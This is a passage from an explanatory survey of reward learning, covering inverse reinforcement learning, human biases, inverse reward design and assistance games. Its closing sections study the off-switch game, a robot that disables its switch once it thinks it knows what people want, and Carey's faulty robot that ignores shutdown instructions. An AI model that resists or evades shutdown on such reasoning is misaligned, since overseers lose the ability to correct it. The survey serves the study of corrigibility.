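Developers usually can't check the error everywhere, so they measure the average error on data like those the system learned from. This average can be tiny while the regret is large. Suppose the nursery door was open once during the recordings, so that one recorded step in 10,000 enters the nursery. If the learned reward is correct except that it misses the penalty of 10, its average error is 0.001. But a robot that uses this reward will take the nursery route on every delivery, with a regret of 7 each time, because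 it picks the route where the learned reward is too high.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic distribution of data allows high regret. In the nursery example, an average error below 0.0007 would keep the robot in the corridor. If only one recorded step in a million entered the nursery, the error would have to be below 0.000007. Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems remain when developers penalize the new policy for differing from an earlier one, as they often do when training language models.

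## What if people choose badly in ways the system does not know?

Boltzmann-rational people make only random mistakes. Suppose the owner's true penalty for mud is w = 3, but the owner is so absent-minded that they cross the rug on one trip in five. A robot that assumes β = 1 and allows any penalty will estimate a penalty of about 1.7, because at that penalty its model predicts going around on 80% of trips. The estimate is too low, but it still ranks the two routes correctly. Random mistakes make a preference look weaker than it is, but they don't make it look reversed as long as the person takes the better option more often than the worse one.

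Systematic mistakes push a person's choices in the same direction every time, so more recordings make the robot more certain of the wrong reward. This happens with the owner who walks around the rug out of habit.

### Joining a gym and going home

One well-studied bias is *hyperbolic discounting*. The earlier examples use exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A hyperbolic discounter instead multiplies it by 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. Experiments suggest that the hyperbolic form describes people better.

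*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. The rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits that follow, and 0 for going home. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

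An exponential discounter never changes plans like this. If a robot assumes that people discount exponentially and choose well, it can only conclude that somebody who pays and never exercises likes paying, or at least doesn't mind it. The Boltzmann model could explain one such purchase as chance, but not the same purchase every January.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds biases like this one to its model of the human and uses Bayesian inference to work out a person's biases and preferences together. Such a system can attribute the unused membership to hyperbolic discounting.

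The designer still has to decide how the person deals with the bias, because the same reward produces different behaviour in each of the three cases Skalse and Abate distinguish. A naive person doesn't foresee the change of mind, so they buy the membership and then go home. A sophisticated person foresees it and never joins. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises.

Suppose the designer gets all this right and wants the robot to plan for the person without the bias, using exponential discounting with γ = 0.9. Joining and exercising is then worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so the robot should encourage it. Now suppose another naive person gets 14 from signing up, −46 from exercising, −30 from leaving the gym without exercising, and the same 30 from the benefits. This person behaves exactly like the first, including how often they make Boltzmann mistakes. But with γ = 0.9,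 joining and exercising is worth −3.1 to them, and their best plan is never to join.

Skalse and Abate proved that this ambiguity arises in nearly every task that ends after a limited number of steps. The exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, which is 0.5 here. So even with a perfect model of the bias, the robot may be unable to determine what the person would do without the bias.

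*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that when the system knew which bias a person had, some biases made the reward easier to infer and others made it harder. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rationality did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one grid, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without seeing a better one. A system that assumes Boltzmann-rationality treats this as evidence that the nearby reward is almost as good.

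### Every reward fits some way of choosing

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so ideally a system would learn a person's biases from the same data it uses to infer the reward. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that this would be difficult even with unlimited data and computing power. He imagines a system that can predict what a person would do in every possible situation. Such a system can imitate the person perfectly, but to do better than the person, it would have to identify which of their actions are mistakes, and its predictions do not contain that information.

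Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a precise version of this difficulty. They describe a person as a pair: a reward R and a *planner* p, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and all their biases. The system knows the person's whole policy π and looks for pairs that produce it, so that p(R) = π. The argument is short:

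1. Take any reward at all, such as one that favours mud.
2. Define a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π.
3. This planner and this reward together fit everything the person does, so behaviour alone cannot rule the reward out.

Watching the owner in more houses doesn't help, because the policy π already covers every situation. Amin and Singh proposed this approach for people who choose well.

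Armstrong and Mindermann then apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible. To see why, take any reward R, and let *max* and *min* be the highest and lowest totals any policy can earn under it. If the robot's policy earns V under R, its regret is max − V if the true reward is R, and V − min if the true reward is −R. These add up to max − min, the worst regret under R, so one of them must be at least half of that. The person's behaviour rules out neither R nor −R.

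For example, suppose one of two routes is worth 1 and the other −1, and the robot cannot tell which is which. If it always takes the same route, its regret may be 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever route is better, and no policy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

Changing the sign of β is enough to make the rug example go wrong. With β = 1 and a uniform prior over w = 0, 1 and 3, three walks around the rug gave w = 3 a posterior of 0.88. With β = −1, the Boltzmann formula describes an owner who tends to take the worse option, and the same three walks give w = 0 a posterior of about 0.85 and w = 3 almost none.

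The recordings give little evidence about whether β is 1 or −1. Averaged over the three penalties, the three walks have a probability of 0.36 if β = 1 and 0.27 if β = −1. That small difference comes from the choice of candidates. If every reward, including the negative reward for each step, changes sign along with β, all the probabilities stay the same in any house.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

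It seems needlessly complicated to suppose that the owner likes mud but perversely avoids it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether a prior that favours simple explanations would exclude this one. They measured the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. In a typical prior of this kind, each extra bit in that program halves the pair's probability.

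They found three absurd pairs that always fit the behaviour and are about as simple as any pair can be:

- **An indifferent planner with a reward of zero.** The owner wants nothing, and follows π whatever the reward is.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for whatever the owner does.** The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for the owner's actual action in each state and 0 for any other.
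- **The double negative of the greedy pair.** The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for the owner's actual action and 0 for any other. The owner hates everything they do and does it for that reason.

Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the three absurd pairs is π with a few lines of code added, so each is close to the simplest pair that fits.

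A sensible description of the owner also has to include which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. If that takes 100 more bits, the sensible pair starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable than an absurd one. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so no data can change that ratio.

Excluding these three pairs by hand would not be enough. We can also reverse the sign of the reward in the sensible pair and use a planner that reverses it back before doing anything else. This new pair produces the same behaviour and is only slightly longer, so a simplicity prior gives nearly the same probability to what the owner wants and to its opposite.

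Some of this argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if building the absurd and reversed pairs adds at most a small number of bits. Given such a language, their claims about those pairs follow rigorously, but what counts as small is a matter of judgement.

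The claim that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. The evidence offered for it is that even a single bias takes a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds after an argument. The result about the opposite reward doesn't depend on this conjecture, so it is harder to dispute.

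Most practical methods exclude these pairs because their designers fix the planner in advance, usually as the Boltzmann formula with a positive β. Such methods may still work, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that their success depends on an assumption that cannot be tested from the data.

### How accurate does the human model have to be?

No fixed planner describes people exactly, so it matters how much error a slightly wrong one causes in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for methods that return the single best-fitting reward. It measures the error in the human model by its *KL divergence* from the person's behaviour, which is the average, over the person's choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of each choice's true probability to the probability the model gives it.

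In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues proved this for tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle. In their example, the person behaves just as the model predicts unless they have one unusual reward, which makes them a billion times more likely to choose actions from a tiny range. The range can be so narrow that the overall difference between the model and the person's behavior is negligible. But if the one recorded action falls inside it, the recording is overwhelming evidence for the unusual reward, and the robot's model doesn't account for that. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide with the recorded actions.

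Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result, which assumes *strong log-concavity*. This roughly means that if somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most 2/c times the divergence, where the constant c measures how strongly log-concave the choices are. A better human model therefore lowers the limit on the error. They also give a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails.

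They derived a limit on the divergence itself for a person who discounts the future more steeply than the model assumes. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 in the model and 0.8 in the person, the limit is 50, which is too high to be useful. If the person's factor is 0.899, the limit is about 1. On its own, the formula is reassuring only when the model's discount factor is already very close to the person's.

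The experiments were more reassuring, because small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go on past lava to a goal worth more, and the system had to infer how much more. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were too short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the system had to infer where the landing pad was.

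Ten real people also played Lunar Lander. They tended to compensate too little for gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate all ten. As they gradually changed the human model from a near-optimal player into this imitation, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. However, that position was the only unknown number in the reward, and a designer would not normally have the correct human model to move towards.

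In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors in the human model do no harm when the data are unlimited. The table gives their results for three common models.

| Assumed human model | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still rank all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions are always the likeliest and no action is impossible | A wrong value of β, if it is positive |
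| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model tolerates the most error in its assumptions about how people choose. It only requires that people take the best action more often than any other, even if their mistakes don't follow the exponential formula. The hyperbolic discounter who keeps going home from the gym doesn't meet this requirement if exercising is the best action.

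Tolerating a wrong β also requires the system to be able to rescale the whole reward. The rug robot cannot, because its designer fixed the penalty for each step at 1. If the owner's true rug penalty is 3 and the true β is 0.5, the owner goes around on 88% of trips, and a robot that assumes β = 1 infers a rug penalty of 2. Going around is better under either penalty. But if the way round grows to nine steps, the robot wrongly crosses the rug.

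None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), showed that even a tiny error in either can lead to a very different learned reward.

Potential shaping explains why a wrong discount factor causes problems. Suppose the robot assumes γ = 0.9, and its learned reward includes shaping with a potential of −5,000 on the two rug squares. This adds −4,500, +500 and +5,000 to the second, third and fourth steps of the direct route. Discounted at 0.9, these changes sum to zero, so the robot can't distinguish this reward from one without them. But if the owner's true discount factor is 0.901, they sum to about 8.6, and the learned reward makes crossing the rug look far better than it is.

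That example needs rewards in the thousands, which a prior could make very improbable. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the candidates must still include the true reward.

They also criticize Hong and colleagues for comparing rewards by the distance between their parameters, since two rewards with similar parameters can rank all policies in opposite orders. Their own measure ignores the scale of the reward, which can make an error look worse than it is. Suppose the owner's penalty is 1.01 and the robot infers 0.99. The robot prefers the wrong route, and their measure counts this as the largest possible error even though the owner loses only 0.02 per trip.

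The divergence in Hong and colleagues' guarantee compares the person's behaviour with what the human model would predict given the person's true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward therefore cannot calculate how wrong the model is.

### Assumptions that could replace rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observation cannot supply these beliefs. People must already share some of them, because they judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree.

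One such assumption could be that a planner is more probable if it does well on average across many randomly chosen rewards. That would count against the indifferent planner and the one that seeks the worst outcome. It would count less against the greedy planner, which often does fairly well.

Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls, although Bob is playing very confidently. She may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, she wants the money. This assumes that an observer can tell what each part of her reasoning stands for, which is easy in a short program with labelled variables but much harder in a brain.

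*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) assumes that a person's values fit together rationally. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, she probably values being vaccinated because she wants to avoid the flu. If Ben picks up a can of anchovies, he may have wanted tuna and misread the label, especially if he is known to hate anchovies. A system could use such connections to predict values that people have never had a chance to act on, such as not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. No experiments support the proposal, and it does not specify what a system should do for someone who smokes only because they falsely believe smoking is harmless.

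Other researchers try to learn the human model from tasks where the reward is already known. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning. In one version, they trained it to predict policies from the known rewards behind them, then searched for the reward that made the network reproduce a new person's policy. In another version, they did not need known rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal.

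Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the accuracy lost by using it instead of an exact planner far outweighed this benefit. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner. They train a network on pairs of behaviour and known reward to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. With enough data and a suitable network, its predictions approach the average reward under the posterior, which Ramachandran and Amir showed is the right one to optimize. The prior is the mix of rewards in the training tasks.

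They tested this on a simulated robot arm. A score of 1 meant being at the goal, and 0 meant being no closer than at the start. In one test, the demonstrator only gestured towards the place where an object should go. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82 on average, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Three imitation methods scored about 0. In another test, the demonstrator reached for a point on the opposite side of the centre from the goal, much like an owner with β = −1, and the method still did almost as well as with perfect demonstrations.

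In a harder test, the demonstrator drew a circle around the wrong place. The robot scored 0.93 at reaching the goal with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, and 0.79 with 80 tasks and 1,000 states per task. With the true reward, it scored 0.96. When the training states left out places that the robot might later explore, the learned reward could contain loopholes.

All the demonstrators were simulated, and the imitation methods had no examples with known rewards to learn from. The method replaces the assumption that people are rational with the assumption that they make the same kinds of mistakes in training and in use. Training also requires the true rewards. Researchers can set these in an experiment by telling volunteers which square to walk to, but they cannot decide how much people mind mud in their own homes.

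Decisions made under uncertainty may also reveal the preferences of people who choose imperfectly. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies how to learn from yes-or-no decisions how a person weighs one kind of mistake against another. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of illness is above 20%. If the doctor is choosing optimally, they must consider missing an illness four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If every patient were obviously ill or healthy, the doctor's decisions would reveal little about this trade-off. Laidlaw and Russell proved that more uncertain decisions make preferences easier to identify, and that an observer can sometimes identify them exactly even when the person does not decide optimally.

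People may also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. A system that treats every early choice as deliberate will misjudge this person. The researchers instead assume that the person chooses better over time, and they consider two ways this could happen.

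A *no-regret learner* is a person whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The system can predict what is best for such a viewer simply by predicting whatever they chose last time. If the viewer's total regret after T choices is at most √T, the system's is at most √T + 1, or about 0.01 per choice after 10,000 choices. But as with error-free comparisons, no method can reliably learn how much better one kind of film is than another.

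Alternatively, the viewer may keep making Boltzmann-style mistakes but learn to estimate accurately how good each option is. The system can then work out the rewards from how often the viewer chooses each option, because the early, ill-informed choices matter less and less.

Both guarantees depend on the person eventually learning, but some people repeat a mistake despite many chances to learn. For example, someone might buy a gym membership every January and never go.

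## What should a system do while it is unsure of the reward?

Suppose the parcel robot assigns a 20% probability to the owner's reward including the penalty of 10 for entering the nursery. The expected reward of the nursery route is then −3 − 0.2 × 10 = −5, against −6 for the corridor, so a robot that maximizes expected reward goes through the nursery. A robot that was certain the penalty was 2 would calculate the same −5 and also go through the nursery.

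The same is true of any posterior that stays fixed while the robot acts. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy is then the one for the average reward, so the robot needs only that average. Uncertainty changes what the robot does only if the robot is cautious or can learn more. A cautious robot might plan for the worst case and take the corridor. A robot that can ask the owner first, and gets a truthful answer, uses the nursery if that is fine and otherwise takes the corridor. Its expected reward is 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−6) = −3.6, which is 1.4 better than going ahead without asking.

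### Reading a written reward in its setting

Caution helps only if the robot is unsure about the right things. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, get this uncertainty from a handwritten reward. They treat the reward as evidence of what the designer intended, and interpret it in the setting the designer wrote it for. Their model of the designer is

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β w · φ(v, M))

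Here v is the list of weights the designer wrote, w is the list of intended weights, and M is the training environment. The features φ(v, M) are the average feature totals of a robot that follows the written reward in that environment. The designer is therefore more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there, and β describes how reliably the designer manages this. Bayes' rule then gives

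P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ(v, M)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ(u, M)) over every reward u that the designer could have written.

Suppose the training environment had no lava. Whatever reward the designer wrote, the robot would have crossed zero squares of lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior. Under inverse reward design, a missing lava penalty is therefore not evidence about what the designer wants, whereas a robot that takes the written reward literally would treat it as a sign that the designer is indifferent to lava.

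Calculating Z(w) is hard because each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums the terms for a random sample of the rewards the designer could have written. The other applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had observed β demonstrations with the feature totals φ(v, M). A larger β means the designer is assumed to be better at writing rewards.

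### Planning for the worst case in Lavaland

To get cautious behaviour, the researchers sampled several rewards from the posterior and had the robot choose the route whose worst score across the samples was highest. Taking the worst reward separately for each square was much more robust than taking it for the whole route. The researchers suspect this is because the whole-route method needs a single sample that happens to give every kind of terrain a low reward.

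Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose one candidate reward gives route A a value of 10 and another gives it −1, while both give route B a value of 0. The worst cases are −1 for A and 0 for B, so the robot picks B. If values are measured relative to A instead, A is worth 0 under both candidates, and B is worth −10 under the first and 1 under the second. The robot now picks A, even though the ranking of the routes under each candidate is the same as before. One solution is to fix the value of the starting position at zero under every candidate, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Another is to use the average features from training as the reference point, which makes it fall back on familiar behaviour.

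The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simpler versions, the robot received either a separate indicator for each terrain type or readings from two sensors that agreed in training. In testing, lava produced the same reading as grass on one sensor and the same reading as a target on the other, so the robot could hack the reward.

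The harder versions had no indicators. For each square, the robot saw 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer had forgotten that lava might exist. The written reward was meant to give 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear formula for these values to 1,000 examples of the safe terrain. In another, they trained a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target, and gave each label its value.

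Robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning ended up in lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This worked even without a lava indicator, because many rewards that would penalize lava's unusual numbers fitted the training map as well as the written reward did. Every method did worse with the classifier. It had to give each square one of its three labels, so it had a good chance of labeling at least one lava square as a target.

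Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would also avoid good things it had never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. Worst-case planning can also give far too much weight to a remote possibility. If the chance of a nursery penalty were only 1%, the nursery route would be worth −3.1 on average, but a robot with that penalty among its samples would still take the corridor, which is worth −6. With 100 samples, the chance that at least one includes the penalty is 63%, so the robot's route would depend partly on which samples it happened to draw.

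Caution doesn't help either if no candidate reward is close to the true one. In Lavaland, if terrain were described by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would fit what the designer wants. The model of the designer also allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to using the posterior well. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the system collects new environments in batches and asks which of several reward functions works best in each. It chooses the questions it expects to be most informative, and plans cautiously while it is still learning. In 12 × 12 grids, this approach was more efficient and accurate than earlier methods and adapted quickly when new features appeared.

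### One reward for each environment

Designers usually want one reward that works in all their training environments. Tuning it can be frustrating, because a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment may spoil it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment instead. The method treats these rewards as evidence about a common intended reward and multiplies their likelihoods, assuming that the designer wrote each one with only its own environment in mind.

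They tested this with 30 people who wrote rewards for five grids, and 60 who wrote them for a robot arm moving near a person, a table and a vase. The participants adjusted sliders until the robot followed a route the researchers had shown them. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. People also found it easier, and in the grid study the average rating for ease and speed rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

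This improvement came from better evidence, not from caution, because the robots planned with the posterior's average reward. Ratner and colleagues also treated the single reward that people wrote for all the environments as evidence. That improved its results, but the separate rewards still did better.

In further tests on grids with five kinds of terrain, the method's advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds. With all five in every environment, each separate reward was as hard to write as a joint one, and with only two, both were easy to write. The saving in time was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although regret stayed lower. In all the studies, people knew exactly what the robot should do because they had seen the correct route, whereas a designer working on a real task would have to decide that too.

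### A game with a shared reward

In these methods, the robot mostly takes whatever evidence people give it. An *assistance game* makes gathering evidence part of the robot's task. It has two players, a human and an assistant, who share a reward function R(s, a, b; θ). Here s is the state, a is the human's action, b is the assistant's action, and θ describes what the human wants. The value of θ comes from a known prior, and only the human can see it. Both players try to maximize the expected value of

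R(s₁, a₁, b₁; θ) + γR(s₂, a₂, b₂; θ) + γ²R(s₃, a₃, b₃; θ) + …

The assistant's success depends on θ, which it doesn't know, so it has a reason to learn θ by watching, asking or waiting. Researchers introduced the idea in 2014 as the "hidden-goal" problem and in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

The human also has a reason to teach the robot. An owner who knows that the robot is watching might take an exaggerated detour around the rug to show that the robot should avoid it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, found that such teaching can be much more efficient than methods based on imitation. But in a related setting, where the human's actions serve purely as a code, the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot interprets them differently than the human intended.

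### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering one action. It can take the action immediately, which bypasses the switch; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the action is worth 3 to the person with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4, and the person knows the actual value but the robot doesn't.

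| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Wait for a person who always decides correctly | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 | 1.8 |
| Wait for a person who tosses a coin | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.1 |

The robot does best by waiting for the reliable person, who will press the switch only when the action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage is the smaller of the loss the person prevents by stopping bad actions and the gain from allowing good ones. Here the loss prevented is 1.6 and the gain is 1.8, so the advantage is 1.6, which is the difference between the value of waiting (1.8) and the value of acting immediately (0.2).

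If the person decides by tossing a coin, the robot does better to act at once. If the person decides correctly with probability p, waiting is worth 3.4p − 1.6, which exceeds the 0.2 from acting at once when p is above about 0.53. So the person doesn't have to be very reliable while the robot is this unsure. But if the robot thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, the person has to be right about 98.7% of the time to make waiting worthwhile. A robot that is completely certain should wait only for someone who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

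In simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A designer could make it more willing to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence justified, but this also made it less useful, and the loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the person first send the robot a signal about their preferences. It similarly concludes that if the person is imperfectly rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to keep its off switch. The coin toss shows that uncertainty is not always sufficient.

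The original game also assumes that asking does not reduce the reward. In the example, the robot would stop waiting even for a perfect judge if each question reduced the reward by more than 1.6. The game assumes too that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this second assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

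| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best plan is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes runs code without waiting for the user, even though the user is perfectly rational.

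If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the user more information, or letting the assistant communicate a little more, made the assistant defer less. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which such an assistant shuts down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the assistant knows what the person has observed.

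### Building houses with an uncertain assistant

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) builds an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in an environment based on the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

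An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong, so it learned that touching blocks tended to lose points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from building so it could place the blocks itself.

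The AssistanceZero algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which plays board games by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and the search uses these predictions to plan.

The assistant also needed a realistic model of the person to train with. Models that only maximized reward built far faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Pure imitation models predicted people well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best assistants trained with a model that combined imitation and planning, based on recordings of just five people.

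With this simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by imitating a human expert built about 3% and saved only four or five actions. Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections, often removing the other misplaced blocks after someone removed one or two.

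This shows that uncertainty about the goal can make an assistant more useful in a fairly complex task. But the conditions were favourable, because any arrangement of blocks was a possible goal and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. They suggest training language models in the same way, with a hidden task in place of the hidden house, so that the models have a reason to ask clarifying questions.

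### When the robot has nothing left to learn

The robot waits in the off-switch game because the person knows something that it doesn't. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that the robot might do even better by learning what the person knows and then acting on its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, have raised this objection to the work of Russell's group at Berkeley.

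Suppose the robot could disable its switch, watch the person until it knew whether the action was good or bad, and then decide for itself. This plan is worth 1.8, the same as letting a perfectly reliable person decide. If the person is right only nine times in ten, letting them decide is worth 1.46, so the robot disables the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in *The Off-Switch Game* that other sources of information could give the robot an incentive to do this.

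One reply is that this robot is doing the right thing, because it knows what the person wants and the person gets 1.8 instead of 1.46. A robot may also stop deferring in some situations before others. One that has watched a million trips past a locked nursery may know all about the owner's views on mud, but it is still unsure about the nursery, so it gains by asking when somebody opens the door.

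The reply works only if the prior and the human model are right, but people most need an off switch when one of them is wrong. A robot that has mistaken the owner's habit of walking around the rug for a dislike of mud will treat any attempt to stop its detours as a mistake by the owner. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a more extreme case, an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

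Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that can take a safe option worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one robot out of ten, a programmer's sign error turns the −50 into 54. The faulty robot believes that the risky option is better whatever the person wants, so no instruction can change its choice, including an instruction to shut down. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The person can never gain more than 2, so using these robots loses on average even though nine out of ten work properly.

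The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey then tried several repairs:

- **Forcing the robot to obey the switch.** The person can recommend the safe option and shut down any robot that ignores the advice. This is worth 0.9 on average, unless the robot can avoid the places where the switch works.
- **Paying the robot to shut down.** A large enough payment makes the faulty robot shut down, but it makes the working robots shut down as well.
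- **Paying it what it expects to earn by carrying on.** This removes the reason to avoid the switch only if avoiding it costs something. If the robot can gain even slightly by avoiding it, for instance by using the switch's parts for something else, it will.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the prior and the reward are badly wrong. The robot would also need a small incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks it feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, but does not give such a description.

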